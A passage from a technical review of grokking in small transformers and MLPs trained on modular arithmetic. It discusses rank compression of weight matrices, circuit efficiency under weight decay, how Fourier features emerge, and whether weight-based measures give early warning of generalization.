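On other tasks, W_Q keeps changing after grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), also a preprint, tracks the gap between its two largest singular values on Dyck, a task about balanced brackets, and on SCAN, which turns commands into sequences of actions. The gap is still small at the grokking step and grows for long afterwards. It hardly changes in control runs, but these have no weight decay, so we can't tell whether grokking or weight decay causes the growth.

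### The embedding and the unembedding

The fall in rank is much easier to see in the unembedding matrix W_U than in the embedding matrix W_E. The figures below come from Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. The first four rows give the number of directions that carry 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. The last three concern the number of directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values.

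| | W_E | W_U |
|---|---|---|
| At step 12,500, runs that had not yet grokked | 44.3 | 60.2 |
| At step 12,500, runs that had grokked | 36.0 | 30.4 |
| At the end, grokked runs | 30.4 | 23.8 |
| At the end, runs that never grokked | 34–44 | 62–73 |
| Needed for the outputs, 3,000 steps after the onset | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Needed for the outputs at the end, runs that never grokked | 23–38 | 53–83 |
| When the number needed had fallen halfway | 26 steps after the onset | 741 steps before the onset |

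A grokked embedding has about 30 directions by the weight-only count, and one that never grokked can have as few as 34, so someone who looked only at W_E could easily confuse the two. The counts for W_U differ widely between the two groups.

The embedding also changes later than W_U, W_in and W_out. The number of embedding directions that the outputs depend on is halfway through its fall at about the onset and continues to fall afterwards. The other three matrices reach their halfway points 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy is about 60%. This agrees with Truong's finding that the embedding is still compressing when the network already generalizes.

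The weight-only count of directions in the embedding W_E is high because it includes many weak directions that the network does not need. At the end of training, the eight or so strongest directions are enough to keep 99% of the test accuracy, and they match the cosine and sine pairs of about four frequencies.

### Counting by accuracy or by outputs

Researchers often find how many directions a network needs by truncating a weight matrix. They keep its k strongest singular directions, set the rest to zero, and run the network on the test pairs. They take the smallest k that keeps 99% of the test accuracy as the number needed.

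Mehendale and Chopra show that this count can fall even if the network depends on as many directions as before, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. Suppose the right answer has an output of 0.15 and the best wrong answer has 0.10. Truncation soon makes the network wrong, since it only has to shift the gap between them by more than 0.05. If further training raises the right answer's output to 0.60, the same truncation may change the outputs just as much and still leave the right answer largest.

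The margin is the difference between the right answer's output and the largest other output. To remove its influence, they also counted the directions needed to keep the outputs themselves within 10%. The two counts disagreed in their MLP, which has 128 neurons with a squaring activation and trains on the mean squared error. Its first weight matrix, W₁, has at most 128 directions.

| Step | Directions needed for 99% of test accuracy | Directions needed to keep outputs within 10% | Median margin |
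|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 (before the onset) | 119.3 | 122.4 | 0.025 |
| 20,000 | 64.9 | 122.3 | 0.470 |
| 100,000 | 89.1 | 127.3 | 0.611 |

The number of directions needed to preserve the network's accuracy falls to about half after grokking and then rises again, but the number needed to preserve its outputs never falls. By the output-based count, an untrained network already needs 116 directions and a network trained on random labels needs 123, so a value of 122 doesn't show whether a network has generalized. The drop in the accuracy-based count measured how hard it had become to change the network's answers.

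In the transformer, the two counts agree. At the end of training, the accuracy count ranges from 7.7 directions for W_E to 13.0 for W_in, and the output count for the four main matrices ranges from 8.1 to 13.0. Three thousand steps before the onset, the output count was between 27 and 53. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing subspace crystallization. It happens at about the same time as the rise in excluded loss, when the network loses its memorized answers.

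Both counts require running the network on test pairs, so neither is a weight-only measure. They are a check on effective rank, which can change without affecting what the network computes.

### A rank that falls because a few directions grow

In the MLP, grokking began at step 12,633 on average, when the effective rank of W₁ was close to its maximum of about 116. Compression, defined as a drop to below 99% of that maximum, began after grokking did in all 15 runs, about 6,400 steps later on average. The same order held in 30 further runs on multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. By step 100,000, the effective rank had fallen only to 104.

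Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value of W₁ roughly doubled, from 112 to 218, while the 63 weakest directions kept their size and the norm grew. The matrix became more uneven because its strongest directions grew, as in the earlier example in which one of ten strong values doubled.

Weight decay therefore had the opposite effect from the one it had in the transformer. It limited the growth of the strong directions, so the effective rank fell by 14.9% without decay but by only 0.5% with a decay of 0.1. The network grokked at every decay value in this range.

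An optimizer setting caused the growth. When AdamW rescales a gradient by its recent size, it adds a tiny constant ε, here 10⁻⁸, to the divisor. Late in training, the gradients in this MLP were smaller than ε, so ε made up most of the divisor and AdamW behaved like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. When Mehendale and Chopra continued three of the runs from step 20,000 with ε = 10⁻⁶, the effective rank ended at 117.8 instead of 104.8, and the test accuracy was the same. The late fall in this network's rank thus reflects its optimizer more than generalization.

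### Does low rank cause grokking?

The timing alone cannot show whether compression helps a network to generalize. If it does, a network whose matrices have low rank from the start should grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product,

$$W = AB,$$

where A has r columns and B has r rows. The rank of W can then never exceed r, however training changes A and B. They applied this to W_in and to W_E, with five seeds for each cap. The finished transformer needs about 13 directions of W_in and 8 of W_E, so only the caps of 8 leave little or no room for the solution.

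Training two matrices in place of one changes more than the rank, even if r is large enough to impose no limit. Gradient descent on a product moves W differently from gradient descent on W itself, and earlier work on linear networks showed that this can speed up training. Weight decay also acts on A and B separately. For any such product,

$$\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2 \ge 2\|AB\|_*,$$

where the right side contains the nuclear norm of W, so decay on the factors amounts to a penalty that favors low rank. To separate the effect of the cap from these side effects, Mehendale and Chopra compared each capped network with a control that was also factorized but had r = 128, which does not limit the rank.

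| Matrix | Largest rank allowed (r) | Runs that grokked | Mean onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | no factorization | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| W_in | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| W_in | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| W_in | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| W_in | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| W_in | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| W_E | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| W_E | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
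| W_E | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| W_E | 16 | 0 of 5 | none |
| W_E | 8 | 0 of 5 | none |

Capping the rank of W_in at 32 did not change when grokking began, and tighter caps delayed or prevented grokking. Capping the rank of W_E stopped 15 of the 20 runs from grokking. Some capped settings have an earlier mean onset than the control, but this is not evidence that a cap helps, because those means exclude the runs that failed to grok.

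The results for W_E are the most surprising, because caps of 16 and 32 leave two to four times as many directions as the finished solution uses. A network may need spare directions while it is learning the solution and be able to drop them afterwards, but the data do not establish this. The result at 32 is worse than at 24, which suggests that five seeds leave a lot of noise. Runs that failed in the time allowed might also have succeeded later, as some of the networks clamped at a high norm did. The W_E control took 18,050 steps on average, and the main transformer runs lasted only 25,000.

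In the MLP, factorization sped up grokking and capping the rank of W₁ slowed it down. An ordinary MLP grokked at about step 12,500, a factorized MLP with no cap at about step 1,700, and one with W₁ capped at rank 32 at about step 4,100. Without the uncapped control, low rank would seem to have made grokking three times as fast. At ranks of 16 and below, the MLP did not grok within 100,000 steps.

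A gentler intervention gave a similar result. Mehendale and Chopra added a small penalty on the nuclear norm of the MLP's first layer from the start of training. The penalty reduced the layer's effective rank at step 11,500 to about 79, compared with 116 without it, but delayed the onset of generalization from step 12,700 to step 16,200. A penalty three times as strong prevented learning.

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, a June 2026 preprint, is more optimistic about such penalties. It proposes a regularizer that encourages low rank but lets the gradient keep or regrow any direction the task needs, and it suggests that this may speed up or stabilize the transition. It concerns networks with normalization layers, where ordinary weight decay can change the effective learning rate without directly making the solution simpler. Mehendale and Chopra's experiments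 used no normalization, so they do not rule out such a benefit in these networks.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Their most direct evidence is that imposing low rank before the transition did not make either architecture grok earlier. The MLP can also grok without compressing, since all five runs with a weight decay of 0.1 grokked while the effective rank of W₁ hardly fell. The experiments don't show whether the transformer can do the same, because the interventions only limit its rank and none keeps it high during the transition. The transformer's rank starts to fall almost 1,900 steps before the onset, while test accuracy is still climbing, so compression could still be part of how it completes the transition.

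## Why would training make the weights sparse, small and low-rank?

Weight decay pushes a network towards the solution that fits the training data with the smallest weights, which is the usual explanation for why grokked networks have small weights. This does not by itself explain why the weights should be sparse in frequency or low in rank. Theoretical work from 2026 tries to explain those properties by following individual neurons through training.

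### General solutions need less weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) made the argument precise in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Once a network fits its training pairs, larger weights can still reduce the loss, but weight decay shrinks the weights. The researchers call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. Suppose a network contains two circuits that both fit the training pairs, one that stores memorized answers and one that computes the sum. If the second is more efficient, training can lower the combined loss and weight-decay penalty by strengthening it and letting the first shrink.

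Grokking also requires the network to learn the efficient circuit more slowly than the memorizing one, or there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues showed in a small simulation that these conditions are sufficient. The simulated network combines two fixed lookup tables, and training adjusts only how strongly each contributes to the output. The general table answers every pair correctly, while the memorized table answers only the training pairs correctly. When the general table needed half as much norm as the memorized one but strengthened more slowly, test loss fell long after training loss. When it needed twice as much norm, test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, test loss fell without a delay.

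Memorizing takes a larger weight norm with every additional training pair. The general circuit's Fourier algorithm already gives the right answer for a new pair, so the weight norm it needs does not depend on the size of the training set. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit, rather than memorizing, needs the smaller weight norm.

Varma and colleagues tested this on transformers of the same size as the standard network, also at modulus 113. They produced memorizing networks by training on random answers, which leave nothing general to learn. They produced generalizing networks by training on large parts of the table, and checked that over 95% of the size of the scores came from Fourier waves. The norm needed for a given score rose with the number of training pairs in the memorizing networks but stayed level in the generalizing ones. The random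 starting point also had a large effect, and a few memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones.

Varma and colleagues ran a stronger test by continuing to train networks that had already generalized. If the argument is right, such a network should go back to memorizing when it has too few training pairs. They trained networks on the whole table and then on a small subset of it. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy dropped to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, this size hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. If a network only needed time to find the general solution, we would not expect it to lose that solution with further training.

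Near the critical size, the two circuits need about the same weight norm, and a network might keep both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy. Another run, on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs before its norm suddenly dropped and test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

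### What efficiency leaves open

The argument compares finished circuits, so it does not predict when the network will switch from memorizing to generalizing. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, the norm peaked by step 200, when the network had memorized its training pairs. By about step 1,500, the Fourier part of the network gave the correct answers higher scores than the rest did, but test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. They list as open questions why the general circuit develops slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

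The critical size also varies. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached a test accuracy of about 70%, while ungrokking networks reached the same accuracy on 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is too simple, because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

Nor is it clear whether the losing circuit should disappear completely. Varma and colleagues proved a theorem about this for circuits that give identical scores on all the training pairs. It assumes that circuit i has a strength wᵢ and costs wᵢ^(1/κ)Pᵢ in norm, where Pᵢ is its norm at standard strength and κ is the power with which scores grow when all weights grow together. With ordinary weight decay, only the cheapest circuit survives if κ is 2 or more. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength,

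$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

At κ = 1.2, the value used in the simulation, a circuit that is half as efficient as another ends up one eighth as strong. Information in the standard transformer passes through more than two weight matrices, which suggests that only one circuit should survive. But the runs that ended with middling accuracy suggest a mixture of circuits, so the theorem's assumptions are probably too simple for this network.

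The largest gap in the weight decay explanation is that some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself has a similar preference, which adds to the effect of decay. This would also explain why grokking takes longer when decay is weaker, but they did not test it.

### Why the features are waves

Efficiency also does not explain why training produces waves in the first place. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, an October preprint, derive them from the training data. They study a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron has a list of weights u for the first number, a list v for the second and a list w for the possible answers. If the first number is x, the answer is always the second number shifted by x. While the weights are small, u changes according to how well w, shifted by x, matches v:

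$$\frac{du_x}{dt} \approx c\left[\frac{1}{P}\sum_{b} v_b\, w_{b+x} - \bar v\,\bar w\right] - \lambda u_x,$$

where the bars mark averages, c is a constant and λ is the weight decay.

Shifting a Fourier wave changes its phase but not its frequency. The waves are therefore eigenvectors of every shift, meaning that a shift only multiplies each wave by a complex number. Rewriting the equation in terms of these waves splits it into a separate equation for each frequency. For example, the frequency-14 part of u grows only from the frequency-14 parts of v and w. Earlier analyses assumed from the start that waves were the right description.

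The theorem behind this equation assumes small weights, gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a neuron function that is smooth and curved near zero. It also assumes that once one input is known, every value of the other input and every answer is equally likely, which is true of the complete addition table. A second theorem covers a random part of the table with some wrong answers. It shows that sampling adds an error that averages to zero, and it bounds the error's size. In experiments, the predicted gradient direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match.

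The curvature matters because it lets a neuron multiply its inputs. Wang and colleagues found that networks generalized poorly with linear or tanh neurons, which have no curvature at zero, and well with squaring or ReLU neurons. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a February 2026 preprint from Yale, reports a related experiment on a network that had already learned addition modulo 23. Replacing ReLU with the square or the absolute value left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with x or x³ cut accuracy to about 4%, which is chance.

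Wang and colleagues also applied their method to a task without Fourier structure, the bitwise XOR of numbers from 0 to 63. The shared eigenvectors for this task are Hadamard patterns, lists that switch between a positive and a negative value. Training produced neurons concentrated on single Hadamard patterns. The analysis covers only the part of training when the weights are small.

### How one frequency wins within a neuron

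Random starting weights contain every frequency, but a trained neuron usually has one. In the network of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, both input numbers pass through the same weights, so each frequency in a neuron has three quantities that matter. These are its strength α in the input weights, its strength β in the output weights and the misalignment D between their phases. The phases are aligned when the output phase is twice the input phase. For small weights,

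$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D,$$

where p is the modulus. A frequency grows faster when its phases are better aligned, and its phases align faster when it is stronger.

Small initial differences in strength decide which frequencies dominate, because when phases are aligned, a frequency's growth rate is proportional to the square of its strength. If one frequency starts 20% stronger than another, then by the time it has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown less than sixfold, and the first is about 21 times as strong.

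The Yale researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins in each neuron. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at equal strength, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. The proof assumes very small starting weights, neurons that square their input, infinitely small training steps, and training on the complete table without weight decay. Training on the complete table leaves no test pairs, so the theorem explains why neurons specialize but not why generalization is delayed.

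Weight decay adds a threshold. If the three components in the equations of Wang and colleagues are aligned and all have strength x, the equations reduce to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Cx^2 - \lambda x,$$

where C is a positive constant. The frequency then grows only if it starts above λ/C. Their general result likewise says that a frequency comes to dominate if it would grow without limit soon enough in the absence of decay, and the time allowed is inversely proportional to λ.

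In their experiments at modulus 113, most neurons shrank to nearly zero and a few grew, each concentrated on one frequency. In a smaller test at modulus 7, about half of 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations had correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them. Weight decay can therefore make both the network smaller and each surviving neuron sparser.

Wang and colleagues also found that the strength of weight decay matters within a narrow range. They trained on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the answers replaced by random ones. Without decay, the network fitted all the training answers but got no test pairs right. With a penalty of 0.0001, it fitted all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and generalized. With 0.0005, it generalized without fitting the wrong answers, and with 0.001 it failed to learn. These penalties, which are part of the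 loss and act through the Adam optimizer, correspond to values about a thousand times as large in AdamW.

### Generalizing while the norm still grows

The Yale researchers also trained their network on 75% of the table, with weight decay, and divided the run into three phases. The division is based on observation and is not part of their theorems.

During memorization, the norm grew quickly and the neurons became partly sparse. Test accuracy reached about 70%, but only because the network gives the same output for a + b and b + a, so it could answer test pairs whose reverse was in the training set. It failed on all other test pairs. In the second phase, the norm kept growing while weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies in each neuron, and test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, the norm fell slowly and test accuracy gradually approached 100%.

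This differs from the main run of Nanda and colleagues, in which the norm was already falling during circuit formation. In the run that Varma and colleagues examined, the norm also peaked early. The two setups differ in many ways:

| | Nanda and colleagues | *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One-layer transformer | Two weight layers, 512 ReLU neurons |
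| Modulus | 113 | 23 |
| Training pairs | about 3,830 (30%) | about 397 (75%) |
| Shrinkage from decay per step | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Norm measured | Sum of squares of all weights | Average norm of a neuron's weights |
| Norm after memorization | Falls | Rises, then falls slowly |

No experiment changes these factors one at a time, so the cause is uncertain. The weaker decay per step probably contributes, because the norm falls only when decay outweighs the gradient. The small starting weights probably contribute too, because they have to grow before the network can give confident answers, whereas the standard transformer starts with many random weights that decay can remove. The difference between transformers and simpler networks probably isn't enough to explain the result, because the norm also peaked during memorization in the MLPs of Truong and colleagues.

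Neither pattern contradicts the efficiency argument that a general circuit needs less norm to produce the same scores. If training is still raising the scores, the total norm can grow even as the network becomes more efficient. In the Yale run, most of the generalization happened before the norm fell.

### Features that change while the loss is flat

The efficiency argument describes training as lowering a combined objective, but a network can improve without its training loss falling. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026), another October preprint, proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The loss depends on how confident the network is, so a network can get every training pair right at almost any loss below that of uniform guessing. While the loss stays flat, the network's average confidence on the training pairs is fixed, but its features and its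 answers to other pairs can still change.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do not train their networks with AdamW. Each training step moves the hidden weights by a fixed distance, in a direction that treats all singular directions of the gradient equally, and moves the output weights by another fixed distance, so weights can keep moving when the gradient is tiny. They track features by measuring how much of the variation in the neurons' outputs depends only on a + b. This Fourier fraction is not a weight-only measure, because computing it requires running the network on the whole table.

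Their two theorems rest on different assumptions:

| | Structured half of the table | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | Any prime from 101 | Primes above an unspecified threshold |
| Training pairs | Pairs for which b − a is the remainder of a nonzero square | Each pair with probability 4/5 |
| Number of neurons | At least p(p² + 3)/2 | p²(p − 1)² |
| Starting weights | In a specially constructed region | Near a point built from the training data |
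| Training loss | Within 0.0201 of uniform guessing | Within 5% of a chosen level |
| Test accuracy | Rises from 0 to 100% | Rises from 0 to nearly 100% |
| Fourier fraction | Gains about 0.1 | Rises at every step, but stays small |

In both cases, the network answers every training pair correctly throughout, and the output weights do not decay. The random-split result holds with probability at least 1 − 2/√p. The structured result needs about 515,000 neurons at modulus 101. Neither theorem shows that training from ordinary random weights reaches the constructed starting regions.

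In the proof for the structured split, one group of neurons gives the correct answers, a second produces harmful scores only on test pairs, and a third contributes nothing to the answers and carries no Fourier signal. Weight decay shrinks the last two groups, so test accuracy recovers and the Fourier fraction rises, while the scores on the training pairs do not change. This resembles the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues describe.

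Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained 20 networks from random weights at modulus 31, with 512 neurons. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, a period they had fixed beforehand, the training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%. Test accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

They then fitted a new output layer to the neurons, using only the training pairs. This reached 90% test accuracy at step 6,500, at least 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did, so the neurons carried usable information before the network used it. In their transformers, however, the same refit lagged behind the network unless they restricted it to the eight strongest frequencies.

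The flat loss depended on careful tuning, and the one-hidden-layer runs at modulus 47 and above failed a stricter criterion. In a transformer at modulus 113, training loss fell by 7–10% during generalization. After Kumar and Sankaranarayanan added an output scale that slowly shrank, the loss rose by a median of 33% while test accuracy climbed. These experiments show that a network can improve while its training loss is flat or rising, but not how often this happens under standard training.

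### How sparsity, size and rank are connected

A matrix that uses only a few frequencies has low rank, because each frequency takes up only two directions. But a low-rank matrix can use every frequency, as happens when all its rows are multiples of the same random vector, which gives it rank one.

Sparse neurons do not guarantee a low rank either. Each neuron in the Yale network had one frequency, but the 512 neurons together used all 11 frequencies available at modulus 23. Like Gromov's exact solution, such a network has a high IPR but a low Gini coefficient, and its weight matrices have nearly full rank. The competition inside neurons can explain a rising IPR, but it does not explain why the standard transformer uses so few frequencies.

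Weight decay does favor low rank if two matrices act one after the other, as in the factorized networks of Mehendale and Chopra. For a product AB with singular values σᵢ and singular directions uᵢ and vᵢ, the nuclear norm, or sum of singular values, satisfies

$$\|AB\|_* = \sum_i (A^{\top}u_i)\cdot(Bv_i) \le \tfrac12\sum_i\left(\|A^{\top}u_i\|^2 + \|Bv_i\|^2\right) \le \tfrac12\left(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right).$$

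The first inequality holds because the product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. The second holds because the directions are perpendicular, so the squared components of A along them sum to at most the squared norm of A, and likewise for B. The two sides are equal when the singular values are split evenly between the factors.

The smallest weight decay penalty on factors A and B with a given product AB is proportional to the product's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a matrix with a hundred singular values of 1 both have squared singular values that add up to 100, so weight decay applied directly to the matrix gives both the same penalty. If the matrix is a product AB, the squared weights of A and B must add up to at least 20 in the first case and 200 in the second.

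The neuron-logit map W_L of the standard transformer is such a product, which could affect the number of frequencies. With the scale of each neuron's weights fixed, the Yale researchers found that a network of 128 neurons had a loss of 0.6 with two frequencies, 0.03 with four and almost zero with all 11. On its own, a penalty on squared weights should therefore favor using all 11.

A penalty on the nuclear norm can reverse this preference. Suppose a fixed number of equally strong neurons divide evenly among the frequencies, with evenly spread phases. The table gives the relative penalty on W_L, at modulus 113, when the right answer has the same lead over the best wrong one.

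| | Five key frequencies of the main run | All 56 frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 4.4 | 1 |
| Nuclear norm | 1 | 1.6 |

Using few frequencies lowers the nuclear norm but raises the sum of squares. This fits the difference between the standard transformer, which uses two to five frequencies, and the Yale network, whose output weights form a single matrix. However, the calculation covers only one matrix and leaves out the embedding, the attention heads and the penalty on the neurons' input weights. AdamW's decay is also not exactly a penalty on squared weights, so the calculation is only a possible explanation for the small number of frequencies.

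## Which measures give warning before test performance improves?

Knowing why a grokked network ends up sparse, small and low-rank does not help somebody who is watching a run before it groks. At that point the network has memorized its training pairs, test accuracy is near chance, and the observer wants to know whether the run will generalize. A measure is a useful warning if it meets three conditions:

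1. It moves before test performance improves.
2. It stays quiet in runs that never generalize.
3. Computing it takes no answers to held-out questions, because anyone who has those can follow test accuracy directly.

The second condition is easy to overlook in a study where every run groks. A warning that appears in every run, however early, doesn't help predict whether a particular run will generalize.

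### Before which event?

Mehendale and Chopra define the onset as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%, but their 29 grokked transformers approached that level gradually. Average test accuracy was already 16% at 3,000 steps before the onset, compared with 1% for chance at modulus 97. It passed 50% about 1,060 steps before the onset and was 82% at 500 steps before. A measure that moves 1,000 steps before the onset therefore gives warning of 95% accuracy, but it moves at about the time accuracy passes 50% and thousands of steps after it passes 10%.

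Test loss can improve later than test accuracy, because confident mistakes on some pairs can keep it high while the network gets more of the others right.

The next table shows several measures on the 95% clock, where negative numbers are steps before the onset. The last column describes the seven transformers that memorized their training pairs but did not grok within 25,000 steps.

| Event in the grokked runs | Steps from the onset | What an observer needs | In the seven failed runs |
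|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier IPR of W_E passes an alarm threshold (median) | −7,625 | Weights, Fourier basis | Passes it in all seven |
| Test accuracy reaches 10% | about −5,000 | Held-out answers | Two end above 10% |
| Restricted loss is halfway down | −1,966 | Training pairs, key frequencies | No figure |
| Effective rank of W_in starts its second drop | −1,888 | Weights | Falls by 15–23%, compared with 60% |
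| Test accuracy reaches 50% | about −1,060 | Held-out answers | Never does |
| Excluded loss is halfway up | −1,026 | Training pairs, key frequencies | No figure |
| Directions of W_out, W_in and W_U that the outputs need: halfway down | −957 to −741 | Inputs without answers | Fall slowly and stay higher |
| The same for W_E | +26 | Inputs without answers | Fall slowly and stay higher |
| Effective rank of W_in falls fastest | +905 | Weights | Peak rate two to five times lower |

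The average step at which accuracy reaches 10% is earlier than in a typical run because accuracy briefly reached 10% at step 500 in three runs.

Restricted loss gives the earliest warning among the measures that track the circuit. Mehendale and Chopra computed restricted and excluded loss on the training pairs, without using held-out answers. But by the time restricted loss had fallen halfway, test accuracy was already far above chance. Excluded loss had risen halfway at about the time test accuracy passed 50%.

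These leads also depend on hindsight. Mehendale and Chopra defined each halfway point using the curve's value 3,000 steps before the onset and its final value, so they had to know when the onset came. They dated the start of the rank drop by working back from its steepest point to the step where the rank first fell at a fifth of its peak rate. Someone watching at that step would have seen only a small dip.

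The length of a measure's lead also depends on the starting point. Average restricted loss was already 2.09 at 3,000 steps before the onset, while guessing uniformly among 97 answers gives a loss of 4.57. Measured from the guessing level, restricted loss was more than halfway down by then, so its lead would be longer than 3,000 steps. The leads are longer still if each measure is dated by its first movement. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss fell.

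Excluded loss also gave no false warning in one run that failed to grok. It never rose in the network that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay.

The number of directions that the outputs need is harder to use as a warning. Three thousand steps before the onset, the grokking transformers needed 28 directions of W_in on average. The one seed that failed to grok at the same weight decay needed 33 at step 5,000 and 26 at the end of training. Its count fell to a level that grokking networks have shortly before they generalize, but its test accuracy was still 8%.

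### The IPR alarm

The Fourier IPR seems suited to giving a warning because it rises early and needs no data. Mehendale and Chopra built an alarm from it by computing its mean and standard deviation over a baseline window at the start of training. The alarm goes off at the first later step where the IPR exceeds that mean by three standard deviations.

They ran the same procedure on other quantities, including the gradient norm (the length of the training loss gradient) and the spectral IPR. The spectral IPR applies the IPR formula to a matrix's singular values, so it rises when a few directions dominate. The negative controls for the MLP were five networks trained on randomly shuffled answers. For the transformer, they were the seven failed runs in the previous table.

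| Network and measure | Baseline window (steps) | Alarm before the onset | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, Fourier IPR of W₁ | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Transformer, Fourier IPR of W_E | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |
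| Transformer, spectral IPR of W_in | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 3,125 |
| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 1,625 |
| | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 750 |
| MLP, gradient norm | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |

This experiment used the first 15 transformer seeds, 14 of which grokked. With the longest window, only nine of those 14 could have given a warning, because the other five had grokked by the time the window closed.

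The Fourier IPR alarm went off before the onset in every run where an early warning was possible, but it also went off in every failed network. It meets the first and third conditions but fails the second completely. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the IPR tracks the progress of training rather than an approaching onset.

The length of the lead depends mostly on the baseline window. In 14 or 15 of the 15 MLP runs, the alarm went off at the first logged step after the window closed, so the lead was the onset step minus the window length. In the transformer, the alarm took longer to go off, but lengthening the window from 2,500 to 5,000 steps still shortened the median lead by 2,375 steps. One would expect this from a score that rises steadily from early in training.

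The seven transformers, whose final test accuracy ranged from 2% to 13%, are imperfect controls. Some might have grokked with more training, as some of the networks that Truong and colleagues held at a high norm did. For those transformers, the alarm would have been early rather than false. This objection doesn't apply to the five MLPs, because they were trained on random answers, which have no rule to learn.

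A stricter threshold did not make the IPR work either. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold on the MLP. Only one, the gradient norm with a window of 5,000 steps and a threshold of three standard deviations, gave an early alarm in every grokked run and no false alarms. They treat this result as exploratory, since one of 63 combinations may succeed by luck. The gradient norm gave five false alarms with a shorter window and three with a longer one. There were also only five controls, and a detector that goes off in 45% of failing networks would stay quiet in all five about one time in twenty.

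The gradient norm requires the training pairs, so it is not a weight-only measure. The spectral IPR is weight-only, and with the longest window it gave only three false alarms in seven. With that window, however, its median lead was only 750 steps, and test accuracy in a typical run was already above 50% when the warning came.

### A lead that its author withdrew

The most specific claim of an early signal came from Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, a preprint about two-layer transformers. It introduced a score for how far a layer's neurons agree on one frequency:

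1. Run the network on all P² pairs and record the output of each neuron.
2. For each neuron, average the outputs over all pairs that have the same sum. This gives a list of P numbers.
3. Transform the list and note the neuron's strongest frequency.
4. Find the frequency that is strongest in the most neurons and take the share of neurons that have it. Rescale this share so that an even spread over frequencies scores 0 and complete agreement scores 1.

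The score is not weight-only, because step 1 runs the network. It also doesn't meet the third condition, because step 2 sorts every pair, including the held-out ones, by its correct answer.

In nine addition runs at five moduli, the score reached 0.80 between 500 and 3,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, with a mean lead of 1,722 steps. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the two shortest leads are only one checkpoint long. Other results in the same preprint suggest that the score does not always give warning. In a one-layer transformer, which is closer to the standard network, the score passed 0.80 1,000 steps after grokking. In a network without attention, it passed 0.80 at step 500, but the network had still not grokked after 15,000 steps. The preprint lists that lead as not applicable, but an observer would have seen a false alarm.

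The preprint also described the score as permutation-tested. A permutation test shuffles the data many times to find out what values arise by chance. Here the shuffle reassigned the strongest frequencies among the neurons. The score depends only on how many neurons share each frequency, which shuffling doesn't change, so every shuffle returned the same score, apart from rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶. The test therefore could not show whether the score differed from chance.

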